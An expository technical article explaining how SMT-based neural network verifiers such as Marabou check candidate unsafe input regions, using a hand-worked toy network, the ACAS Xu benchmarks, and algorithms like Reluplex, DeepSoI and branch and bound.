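# Checking candidate unsafe regions of a neural network with SMT-based verifiers such as Marabou

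## Networks, input boxes and safety properties as yes-or-no questions

Neural network verification uses a computer program to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set, or to find an input on which it does not. Ordinary testing runs the network on one input at a time, while a verifier checks a whole region at once, usually one containing infinitely many inputs.

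A sampling method, a clustering step or an engineer may identify a range of inputs, some of which might cause a network to give dangerous outputs. Until somebody checks it, that range is only a *candidate region*. Marabou, an open-source verifier written largely by researchers at Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, can check the region if the user first expresses the suspicion as a precise yes-or-no question.

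### A network and a box of inputs

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers: an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Each layer is a list of values, one per node. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper from which Marabou descends, write the values of layer *i* as

V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_{i−1} + B_i)

where W_i is a matrix of weights and B_i a list of constants known as biases. So each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds its bias and applies ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", which is the function max(0, z). A node is *active* when its sum is positive and passes through unchanged, and *inactive* when its sum is negative and the result is zero. The output layer usually omits the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. Training sets the weights and biases. After that the network is just a function N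 from inputs to outputs, and this function is what a verifier examines.

A toy network that anyone can evaluate by hand has two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2

Suppose the output is unsafe whenever y ≥ 0.21. At the input (0.5, 0.9) the first hidden node gives 0.4 and the second gives 0, so y = 0.4, which is unsafe. At (0.9, 0.3) the hidden nodes give 0.2 and 0.6, so y = −0.4, which is safe. These two evaluations don't show whether the output is safe at any other input.

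A *box*, or hyperrectangle, is a set of inputs given by a lower and an upper bound on each input variable. For the toy network a box is a rectangle in the plane. Say that some search method has proposed three of them as unsafe:

- A = [0.8, 1] × [0.8, 1]
- B = [0.6, 0.8] × [0.6, 0.8]
- C = [0.5, 0.7] × [0.4, 0.6]

The first interval bounds x1 and the second bounds x2. Neither of the two points above lies in any of these boxes.

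A box needs a pair of bounds for each input variable, so larger networks can need many more of them. A box around an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image has 128 pairs. Many boxes are built around a single input, for example by letting every coordinate change by at most some δ. Katz and colleagues use such boxes to test whether small disturbances change a network's decision. Other boxes are built from data. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which each box is the smallest one that contains the numerical encodings of many rewordings of a sentence. Because a box bounds each variable separately, it cannot express a condition such as "x1 stays above x2", and it may include combinations of values that never occur in use.

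### Asking for a violation

A *safety property* is a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in a stated region. Write P(x) for "x lies in the region" and S(y) for "the output y is acceptable". The property then reads: for every x, if P(x) then S(N(x)). No program can run through infinitely many values of x one by one, but there is an equivalent statement that is easier to work with. The property holds exactly when no x satisfies P(x) while N(x) fails S. With Q for the unacceptable outputs, the negation of S, the verification problem becomes:

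*Is there an x such that P(x) and Q(N(x))?*

Brix, Müller and colleagues present both forms in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. They took the second from the convention of SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true.

A question of this form is called a *query*, or a *violation query* when Q describes the bad outputs. For box A of the toy network, the violation query is whether some x1 and x2, both between 0.8 and 1, give y ≥ 0.21. A verifier returns *sat*, for satisfiable, if such an input exists, and normally supplies one, called the *witness*. It returns *unsat* if none exists. If it runs out of time or memory, or its method is too coarse to decide, the result is *unknown*.

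Newcomers tend to find that the words run the wrong way round. "Satisfiable" sounds like success, yet on a violation query sat means that the network breaks the property, and unsat is the good news. (For someone who proposed the box as unsafe, of course, sat is the answer that bears the proposal out.)

Whether a sat result indicates a problem depends entirely on what the user wrote as Q. When Katz and colleagues compared their program with general-purpose solvers, they used eight queries of the form "this output is at least c", which they knew to be satisfiable, and sat was neither good nor bad. Writing the *desired* behaviour as Q by mistake is dangerous, because a careless reader could take sat for a proof of safety when it shows only that the network behaves well on at least one input in the box.

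Some tools and competitions avoid the problem by reporting on the property instead of the query. Under the rules of VNN-COMP, every specification describes a counterexample, so unsat proves the property. The scoring scheme that Ladner and colleagues set out uses "hold" and "violated" for the two results. The meanings of these words can differ between tools, so they need checking against the manual. In MathWorks' MATLAB function for verifying robustness, "violated" means that *all* the outputs reachable from the region lie in a wrong class. If a box contains both correctly and wrongly classified inputs, the property is violated under VNN-COMP's rules, but the MATLAB function returns "unproven".

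### ACAS Xu, the standard example

Much of the field's early work used a set of 45 neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu tells the aircraft (the "ownship") whether to turn when another aircraft (the "intruder") is near. Its developers first stored this advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about fitting the table on certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained the networks to reproduce the table. The 45 prototype networks together take up less than three megabytes.

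Katz and colleagues describe five inputs to each network: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's (both in radians), and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft in feet per second. The previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers reduced to nine values, determine which of the 5 × 9 = 45 networks to use. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak right, strong right, weak left and strong left, and the system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score. Every network has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLU nodes. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any number of simulations leaves gaps between the tested points.

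Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. The third, φ3, concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship: in that situation "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. As a box, the situation is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π
980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200
960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

The original definition gives only lower bounds for the last three variables. The angle cannot exceed π, and 1,200 feet per second is the highest speed in the broadest of the ten properties, so these are the natural values with which to close the box. The violation is that "clear of conflict" (COC) does score lowest:

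y_COC ≤ y_weak right
y_COC ≤ y_strong right
y_COC ≤ y_weak left
y_COC ≤ y_strong left

All four inequalities must hold at the same input. Because they use ≤, a tie for the lowest score conservatively counts as a violation. Reluplex, the program of Katz and colleagues, returned unsat for φ3 on all 42 networks to which the property applies, in a total computing time of just under eight hours.

Other properties take slightly more work to express. φ5 requires the network to advise "strong right" when the intruder is close and approaching from the left. The network violates this if any one of the other four scores is at or below the score for "strong right", so the query joins the inequalities with "or", whereas φ3 uses "and". A user can write the "or" into the query or run four separate queries, in which case the property holds only if all four return unsat. The region for φ6 consists of two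 boxes, one with the intruder on the left and one with it on the right, which can be handled the same way.

The second property, φ2, required that "clear of conflict" never be the *worst*-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the intruder is far away. Reluplex's results were correct, but a person has to choose what counts as unsafe, and φ2 included acceptable behaviour. The ACAS Xu networks and all ten properties are still used as a benchmark, with 186 pairings of network and property in the 2026 competition.

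### SMT solvers and the line from Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou is an SMT (*satisfiability modulo theories*) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true when its smallest parts are statements from some mathematical theory, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers. In a violation query, the bounds of the box, the weighted sums inside the network and the inequalities on its outputs are all linear, but the ReLUs are not. Katz and colleagues therefore extended the theory with the statement ReLU(x, y), which is true exactly when y = max(0, x). The network, box and unsafe condition can then be written as one list of constraints on variables for the inputs, hidden nodes and outputs. According to Marabou's documentation, the answer is sat if some assignment of values to all these variables satisfies every constraint, and unsat if none does.

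Reluplex (2017) was a proof of concept built around GLPK, an open-source linear programming package. Its replacement, Marabou, was rewritten from scratch with its own linear programming engine. It handles more kinds of network and can analyze a network's structure as a whole (*The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which supports more than ten types of non-linear constraint and can produce a proof of an unsat answer. By default, this version uses a newer procedure, DeepSoI, instead of Reluplex.

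A *sound* verifier never declares a property proved when it is false. A *complete* verifier, given enough time and memory, decides every query of the kind it supports. Two entrants in the 2026 competition each lack one of these guarantees. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, is incomplete by design. It first searches for a counterexample and then computes guaranteed but loose limits on the network's output. If those limits exclude a violation, it returns unsat; otherwise it returns unknown. SobolBox evaluates the network at many sample points, pushes the most extreme ones further by optimisation, and returns unsat if the outputs it has reached are all outside the unsafe range. It may have missed the worst input, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

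Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of Reluplex are sound and complete. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so they did not claim that the program itself was fully sound. Marabou's core procedure is also complete for ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions, but this guarantee does not cover smoothly curved activation functions such as the sigmoid.

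### Writing a query down

In practice a query comes in two parts. The network is usually a file in the ONNX format, a common standard for storing trained models. The region and the output condition go either into a short program or into a second file, in a language called VNN-LIB. Suppose that `toy.onnx` contains the toy network. In Marabou's Python interface, the violation query for box A is then:

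```python
from maraboupy import Marabou

net = Marabou.read_onnx("toy.onnx")
x = net.inputVars[0].flatten()
y = net.outputVars[0].flatten()

net.setLowerBound(x[0], 0.8)
net.setUpperBound(x[0], 1.0)
net.setLowerBound(x[1], 0.8)
net.setUpperBound(x[1], 1.0)

net.setLowerBound(y[0], 0.21)   # the unsafe condition

result = net.solve()
```

Python indexes from zero, so `x[0]` is x1. The first four bounds make up P and the fifth is Q. Checking boxes B and C requires changing only the numbers.

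Marabou's *ONNX Example* shows how two queries with different output bounds can bracket a network's largest output. The network maps an 8-by-16 image to two numbers, and the input box lets every pixel vary by 0.03 around a mid-grey of 0.5. Asking whether the first output can reach 6 should return sat, and asking whether it can reach 7 should return unsat. Together, these results mean that the output's largest value on the box is at least 6 but less than 7. Further queries could narrow that range as far as time allows.

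The same question about box A looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0, after an opening line that gives the version number:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 0.21))
```

A user can pass the two files to Marabou with a one-line command, as a tutorial in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) shows. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced version 2.0 of the language in December 2025, after the Marabou 2.0 paper, so a given installation may still expect the older syntax, in which variables have plain names such as X0 and Y0.

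*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network in a separate file so that the verifier can work on the same file that will be deployed, and nobody has to trust a translation of it. Networks run on floating-point numbers, which computers round, but many verifiers reason as if the arithmetic were exact. Under the standard, a user who writes `real` in a declaration permits the verifier to do this and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

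## How an SMT-based verifier decides a query

Marabou alternates between linear reasoning, which is fast but approximate, and case splits, which are exact but can multiply quickly. The query on box C of the toy network is small enough to work through both by hand. It is satisfiable if some x1 between 0.5 and 0.7 and some x2 between 0.4 and 0.6 give y ≥ 0.21. The largest value of y on this box is 0.2, so the answer is unsat, but the margin is only 0.01 and the fastest methods fail to prove it.

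### Writing the network as constraints

Every hidden node gets two variables: z for its weighted sum and h for its value after the ReLU. The query for box C is then this list:

```
z1 = x1 + x2 - 1
z2 = x1 - x2
y  = h1 - h2
0.5 <= x1 <= 0.7
0.4 <= x2 <= 0.6
y >= 0.21
h1 = ReLU(z1)
h2 = ReLU(z2)
```

All but the last two lines are linear, and linear constraints are easy to handle because the simplex method, a standard algorithm, either finds a solution or shows that there is none. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. A user could rewrite each one as a choice ("either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0") and give the result to a general-purpose solver, but n ReLUs give up to 2^n combinations of choices.

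Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight ACAS Xu test queries, with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi quickly solved the three queries for which it needed no case splits and timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It treats each ReLU as a single constraint and delays choosing a phase (active or inactive) for as long as possible.

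Marabou 2.0 adds a third variable for each ReLU, a = h − z, which can never be negative. Forcing a ≤ 0 makes the ReLU active, since then h = z, and forcing h ≤ 0 makes it inactive. Fixing a phase therefore only moves a bound on an existing variable, whereas adding new equations would require the simplex engine to recompute its table from scratch. In their description of Marabou 2.0, Wu and colleagues report that avoiding new equations cut the engine's running time by more than half.

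### Propagating bounds from the box

Before searching for anything, the verifier works out how large and how small each variable can be. For a weighted sum, the largest possible value takes the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative one. On box C:

- z1 lies between 0.5 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.1 and 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3.
- z2 lies between 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.
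- h1 and h2 therefore both lie between 0 and 0.3.
- y = h1 − h2 is at most 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

Since 0.3 is above 0.21, these bounds do not rule out a violation. They are loose because they treat h1 and h2 as independent. h1 reaches 0.3 only when x1 is 0.7 and x2 is 0.6, but h2 is 0 only when x1 is no larger than x2, so no input produces both values.

The bounds can also fix a ReLU's phase. If the lower bound of z is zero or more, the ReLU is active throughout the box, and if the upper bound is zero or less, it is inactive throughout. In both cases the verifier can replace the ReLU with a linear equation. The bounds on box C fix neither ReLU of the toy network, because both sums range from −0.1 to 0.3, but a smaller box gives tighter bounds and so tends to fix more phases. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter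 bounds fixed the rest.

Marabou repeats this propagation over all constraints before the search begins. It also merges variables it finds to be equal and removes those it finds to be constant. During the search, it tightens the bounds again for every new set of phase choices. By default, it does this with a more precise analysis called DeepPoly or CROWN, which passes linear expressions from layer to layer instead of numbers.

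### The relaxation and its false alarms

The next step is to replace each undecided ReLU with linear inequalities that every true pair (z, h) satisfies. With l and u as the lower and upper bounds of z, they are:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

These lines enclose a triangle in the plane. The ReLU follows two of its sides, and the rest of the triangle contains pairs the network can never produce. Marabou's simplex engine can now search for a solution to the whole list of constraints. If even this looser list has no solution, the original query is unsat.

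For box C, l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, so the third inequality for h1 is h1 ≤ 0.75(z1 + 0.1) = 0.75(x1 + x2 − 0.9). Since h2 is at least 0 and at least x1 − x2, this gives

y ≤ 0.75(x1 + x2 − 0.9) − max(0, x1 − x2)

Raising x2 always increases the right-hand side, so x2 should be 0.6. Raising x1 also increases it until x1 reaches 0.6. Beyond that point, each unit increase in x1 adds 0.75 through the first term and subtracts 1 through the second. The maximum is therefore at (0.6, 0.6), where the bound is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225.

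That is better than 0.3 but still above 0.21, so the relaxed query has a solution: x1 = x2 = 0.6, h1 = 0.225, h2 = 0. At the same input, the real network gives h1 = 0.2 and y = 0.2, so the solution is a *false alarm*, a violation that exists only in the relaxation. A verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

### Reluplex: repairing one ReLU at a time

Reluplex, the original procedure, starts with an assignment that may break some constraints and repairs it step by step. The simplex method works the same way for linear constraints. It keeps a table of equations that express some variables in terms of the others. When a variable is outside its bounds, simplex shifts another variable to bring it back, rearranging the table first if necessary (a *pivot*). If every variable that could bring it back is already at its limit, the constraints contradict each other and the answer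 is unsat.

Reluplex adds repairs for ReLUs. If h differs from max(0, z), it can change h to match z, or change z to match h. Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with one input x and two hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose output is the sum of the two. The query asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Writing z1, h1, z2 and h2 for the hidden variables of this little network, the run goes as follows:

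1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal h1 + h2, so Reluplex raises h1 to 0.5.
3. Now h1 = 0.5 but z1 = 0, which breaks the first ReLU. Reluplex raises z1 to 0.5.
4. Since z1 must equal x, it sets x to 0.5.
5. Since z2 must equal −x, it sets z2 to −0.5. The second ReLU then requires h2 = 0, which is already its value.

Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is a witness. Reluplex did not have to split on either ReLU.

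Repairs can also loop, because fixing one ReLU may break an equation, and fixing that equation may break the ReLU again. Katz and colleagues therefore counted the repairs to each ReLU and split on it when the count reached five, a threshold they chose by experiment.

### DeepSoI: minimising the total error

The newer procedure, DeepSoI, avoids these cycles by never leaving the relaxation. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, define the error of a ReLU as

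E = min(h − z, h)

Inside the triangle, neither term can be negative. The first is zero when the point lies on the active side of the ReLU, and the second is zero when it lies on the inactive side. The cost function adds up the errors of all ReLUs, so it is zero exactly when every ReLU constraint holds. A point in the relaxation with zero cost is therefore a genuine witness.

Simplex cannot minimise this cost directly, because the "min" makes it non-linear. DeepSoI therefore chooses one of the two terms for each ReLU, which leaves a linear cost that simplex can minimise. It then picks a ReLU at random, switches its term and minimises again. It accepts the switch if the new cost c′ is no higher than the old cost c, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−β(c′ − c)), with β = 10 in the experiments. Accepting some increases lets the search escape local minima. The search stops when the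 cost reaches zero, when it has tried every combination of terms, or when it has rejected a set number of switches (two, in the experiments).

Box C has only four combinations. With y ≥ 0.21 imposed, the lowest costs are:

| Term for h1 | Term for h2 | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| active (h1 − z1) | active (h2 − z2) | 0.01 |
| active (h1 − z1) | inactive (h2) | 0.01 |
| inactive (h1) | active (h2 − z2) | 0.21 |
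| inactive (h1) | inactive (h2) | 0.21 |

No combination reaches zero, so no input satisfies the query. The remaining 0.01 is the gap between the network's true maximum of 0.2 and the threshold. A run that tried all four rows would return unsat. With a limit of two rejections, it would probably stop before trying them all, because a switch from a cost of 0.01 to 0.21 is accepted only about 14% of the time. Trying every combination is impractical on a network with hundreds of ReLUs, so proofs of unsat also need case splits.

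Wu and colleagues ran 990 queries on three sets of image classifiers and a set of networks that steer taxiing aircraft, allowing an hour of processor time for each query. A search that only solved the relaxation at each step answered 463. Adding DeepSoI, with everything else unchanged, raised this to 711. Gurobi, given the same starting bounds and an exact encoding of the ReLUs, answered 673, though it did better than DeepSoI on the smallest of the handwritten-digit networks. Compared with ERAN, another complete verifier, a DeepSoI configuration running on two threads answered far more satisfiable queries and about as many unsatisfiable ones. The advantage on satisfiable queries is useful for checking a proposed unsafe region, because a sat answer would confirm that the region is unsafe.

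### Splitting box C

When neither bounds nor repairs decide the query, Marabou makes a case split. It picks an undecided ReLU, solves the query with that ReLU active, then restores the earlier bounds and solves it again with the ReLU inactive. The query is sat if either case is sat, and unsat if both are unsat. If a case is still undecided, Marabou splits it again.

Splitting on h1 settles box C:

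- *h1 active.* Now h1 equals x1 + x2 − 1 exactly. Since h2 ≥ x1 − x2, y is at most (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 − 1, and x2 is at most 0.6. So y ≤ 0.2.
- *h1 inactive.* Now h1 = 0, so y = −h2 ≤ 0.

Both limits are below 0.21, so the answer is unsat. The verifier did not have to split the second ReLU, because one of the triangle's inequalities was enough. Plain interval bounds would still have failed in the active case, where h1 can be as large as 0.3 and h2 as small as 0.

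The choice of ReLU affects how long the search takes. While DeepSoI runs, Marabou records how much the cost changes each time it switches a ReLU's term, and keeps a running average in which recent changes count for more. It then splits on the ReLU with the highest average. On box C, switching h1 changes the cost by 0.2 and switching h2 changes it by nothing, so this rule favours h1. (The averages are unreliable early on, so Wu and colleagues used a fixed order for the first few levels of splits.)

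For φ3, the head-on encounter described above, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits over 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network. The maximum nesting depth averaged about 22 splits. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so Reluplex explored a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations. Another property, φ1, took 1.5 million splits on the 41 networks where Reluplex finished, and it timed out on the other four. Part of the saving comes from undoing several splits at once. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the first five alone, the search can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

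Search order also matters, mainly when the answer is sat, because the verifier can stop at the first witness, whereas proving unsat requires closing every case. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each case was to contain a witness and visited the most promising first. Over 690 image-classification problems, their method was up to 80 times faster than existing ones, with the largest gains on problems that had a violation.

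### Cutting the box instead

A verifier can also divide the query by cutting the box. If it cuts box C at x1 = 0.6, both halves are easy:

- *x1 from 0.5 to 0.6.* The upper bound of z1 falls to 0.2, so h1 ≤ 0.2 and y ≤ 0.2.
- *x1 from 0.6 to 0.7.* The lower bounds of z1 and z2 are both exactly 0, so both ReLUs are active throughout and y = 2·x2 − 1 ≤ 0.2.

Marabou's parallel mode divides a query among several processor cores. By default, it cuts the input box if the network has at most ten inputs and splits on ReLUs if it has more. It therefore cuts the input box for an ACAS Xu query, which has five inputs. For a query on a 128-pixel image, splitting on ReLUs makes sense because halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds deeper in the network. A core that proves its part unsat can take over a piece of another core's part. The *portfolio* mode gives every core the same query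 with a different random seed, in the hope that one run of DeepSoI finds an answer quickly.

### Why the search is correct and always ends

Suppose a violating input exists. That input and the values the network computes from it form a solution that satisfies every constraint in the list. Bound propagation removes only values that no solution can take, so it does not remove this one. The relaxation includes everything the network can do, so it also contains the solution. At a case split, the ReLU's sum at this input is either at least zero or at most zero, so the solution falls in one of the two cases. Some open case therefore always contains it, and the search cannot return unsat. Marabou returns sat only for an assignment that satisfies all the constraints, including the ReLUs. The soundness proof that Katz and colleagues gave for Reluplex is similar.

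The search ends because a network has finitely many ReLUs. Each split fixes one of them, so no chain of splits can be longer than the number of ReLUs. Once every ReLU is fixed, the constraints are all linear and simplex gives an exact answer. Simplex can cycle, but standard rules for choosing pivots prevent this. The verifier must also stop repairing at some point and split, so Reluplex limits the number of repairs.

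None of this puts a practical limit on the running time. With n ReLUs there may be 2^n chains to finish, and verification is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every query. Membership in NP is the easier half of the proof. Given the right phase for every ReLU, a computer can confirm a sat answer by solving one set of linear constraints.

The other half shows that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of m clauses, each of which is true if at least one of three variables or negated variables is true, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns such a formula into a ReLU network with one input v for each variable:

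1. The expression 2·ReLU(v − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(v − 1) is 0 up to v = 0.5 and climbs to 1 at v = 1. It stands for "the variable is true".
2. A mirror image, 2·ReLU(0.5 − v) − 2·ReLU(−v), is 1 at v = 0 and falls to 0 at v = 0.5. It stands for "the variable is false".
3. For each clause, the network adds the three relevant values to get s, and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which caps the total at 1.
4. The output is the sum over all clauses.

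When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot produce an output of m unless the formula has a solution, because if rounding them to 0 or 1 makes a clause false, all three of the clause's terms were already zero before rounding. So the formula has a solution exactly when some input in the box [0, 1]^n gives an output of at least m, which is an ordinary violation query with one box and one threshold.

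Katz and colleagues published the first proof in 2017, using a different method to keep real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. The method doesn't work as printed, because it requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, which is true of every x between 0 and 1. Wurm's construction doesn't use this method, and the theorem still holds. Wurm also describes a result by Soltanalian that the problem remains hard under small random changes to a network's weights, so the hardness doesn't depend on a few networks with unusually precise weights.

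### What changes with sigmoid and tanh

The argument for termination relies on a ReLU being made of two straight pieces. Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so no finite number of splits turns them into linear equations. Some gap remains between the curve and the lines that bound it, however narrow the range.

Marabou handles these two functions by refining an approximation. It encloses each curve with straight lines, solves the resulting query, and checks any solution against the real function. If the solution doesn't fit the function, Marabou adds lines that exclude it and solves the query again. An unsat answer is as sound as before because the lines always enclose the whole curve. A user can confirm a proposed witness by running the network on it. But the refinement may never end, particularly when the network's largest output is very close to the threshold.

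### GPU verifiers and incomplete ones

Splitting a problem and bounding each part is known as *branch and bound*, and most complete verifiers now use some form of it. They differ mainly in how they compute the bounds. Marabou runs on ordinary processors and uses both linear programming and bound propagation. α,β-CROWN, its best-known counterpart, mostly uses bound propagation alone, which runs well on a graphics processor (GPU) because it consists largely of matrix multiplications.

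Box C shows what this involves. For the undecided h2, any line h2 ≥ α·z2 with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit. Combining it with the upper limit on h1 gives

y ≤ 0.75(x1 + x2 − 0.9) − α(x1 − x2)

This is at most 0.3 with α = 0, 0.25 with α = 1, and 0.225 with α = 0.75, which is the same bound the triangle relaxation gives. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to find the tightest bound, which lets it approach the precision of linear programming without running simplex. It would still need a case split for box C. The β refers to similar adjustable numbers for the constraints that case splits add.

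Adjusting the slopes means that a split can sometimes loosen the bound, which cannot happen with the plain triangle relaxation. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested α,β-CROWN and found that the bound never worsened along 97–99% of the chains of splits in four of their five networks, but along only 72% in the fifth. Because the bounds usually improve steadily, they fixed several ReLUs at a time and skipped the steps in between, which cut the average running time by 17–30%.

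α,β-CROWN also looks for violations before it tries to prove anything, by following the network's gradient towards the unsafe outputs. On four sets of image-classification queries, Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, report that this search found all 307 of the violations that the verifier reported, before any case splits.

A sound but incomplete verifier, such as SuperSimple, computes its bounds once and stops. On box C, intervals, propagated lines and the full triangle relaxation would all have led to unknown, and a user could not have distinguished box C from a box with a real violation that the tool had missed. When such a verifier returns unsat, the result is as good as a complete verifier's. A user with thousands of proposed boxes could run a fast incomplete verifier on all of them first, then use Marabou only on those that return unknown.

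### Reusing work on nested boxes

Methods that propose unsafe regions often produce many overlapping or nested boxes, and shrinking a box until it verifies takes a series of queries. Marabou normally solves each query from scratch, but some of what it derives for one box also holds for others.

An unsat case can yield a reusable *conflict*, a set of ReLU phases that cannot all occur together in any solution. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) extracts conflicts from the proof that Marabou can construct for an unsat case. The case may lie under many nested splits, but the proof often uses only a few of them, and recording just those gives a shorter conflict that rules out more of the remaining search. A separate SAT solver stores the conflicts and checks new cases against them.

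In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues reuse conflicts from one query in the next. They prove that this is sound if the network is the same, the new box lies inside the old one, and the new unsafe condition is the same or stricter. A combination that no input in the large box can produce is impossible in any smaller box within it, but conflicts from a small box cannot be reused in a larger one.

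For example, suppose Marabou first runs the query y ≥ 0.21 on the toy network over the whole unit square, [0, 1] × [0, 1]. It finds that h1 must be active to satisfy the query, because y ≤ 0 when h1 is inactive. This also holds on every box inside the square. When the user later runs the query on box C, Marabou can treat h1 as active from the start. The relaxation then gives y ≤ 0.2, so the query is unsat without any splits.

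If the large box is itself unsat, every box inside it is unsat too and there is nothing left to check. Reuse pays when the large query returned sat or timed out. Elsaleh and colleagues tested both situations:

- *Cutting a box after a timeout.* They took 491 queries from the training of a neural network that serves as a safety certificate for a spacecraft's docking controller, and halved a box each time Marabou ran out of time on it. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times.
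- *Finding the largest safe box around an image.* They used 1,000 images of handwritten digits and searched for the size at which the network's classification could first change. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times, and the number of images finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.

The first figure leaves out 189 easier queries that needed no cutting and so could not benefit from reuse. In the second test, more than four-fifths of the images remained unfinished even with reuse. When checking a batch of nested candidate regions, it helps to run the largest box first and keep its conflicts, even if that query times out.

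### Looking ahead before splitting

Learned conflicts come from cases the verifier has already solved. Lookahead instead tries out splits briefly to see what they would lead to. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, used this to choose which ReLU to split on in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and solved up to 57% more queries.

Davis and Wu's method uses the trials to collect facts before the search begins. It fixes each undecided ReLU as active, runs a quick round of bound propagation, and then does the same with the ReLU inactive. If one phase leads to a contradiction, the ReLU must be in the other. If a phase forces another ReLU into a particular phase, the method records an implication, such as "if this one is active, that one is inactive". A SAT solver combines these *lookahead lemmas* during the search, closes cases that contradict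 them, and uses them to shorten learned conflicts. On box C, both phases of h1 lead to a contradiction, so the query is unsat before the search starts.

They compared Marabou with and without the method, with 20 minutes for each query. Both versions learned conflicts as PICID does.

| Benchmark | Unsat, before → after | Sat, before → after | Timeouts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
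| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
| SafeNLP (text classification) | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |

The trials took 2.6% of the total time on ACAS Xu and 19.2% on MNIST, where a few large queries accounted for most of that time. The gains were smaller in α,β-CROWN, with one to four more unsat answers on each of four image benchmarks.

Lookahead lemmas improve Marabou's performance almost entirely on unsat answers. With them, Marabou found 21 fewer violations on SafeNLP, and its average time for a sat answer on ACAS Xu rose from 53 to 116 seconds. Davis and Wu attribute the SafeNLP loss to chance, because the lemmas change the search order and a case with a witness may now come later. The lemmas are therefore a good way to rule out boxes wrongly proposed as unsafe. To confirm boxes that are unsafe, it makes more sense to start with a direct search for a violating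 input, as α,β-CROWN does.

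## What sat, unsat and unknown establish about a candidate region

"This region is unsafe" can mean that the region contains at least one bad input, or that every input in it is bad. With R for the box and Q for the unacceptable outputs, the two claims are:

- *weak reading*: some x in R satisfies Q(N(x))
- *strong reading*: every x in R satisfies Q(N(x))

A violation query tests the weak reading directly. If Marabou returns sat, the witness is a bad input inside the box, so the region is a true positive. If Marabou returns unsat, the box contains no bad input, so the region is a false positive.

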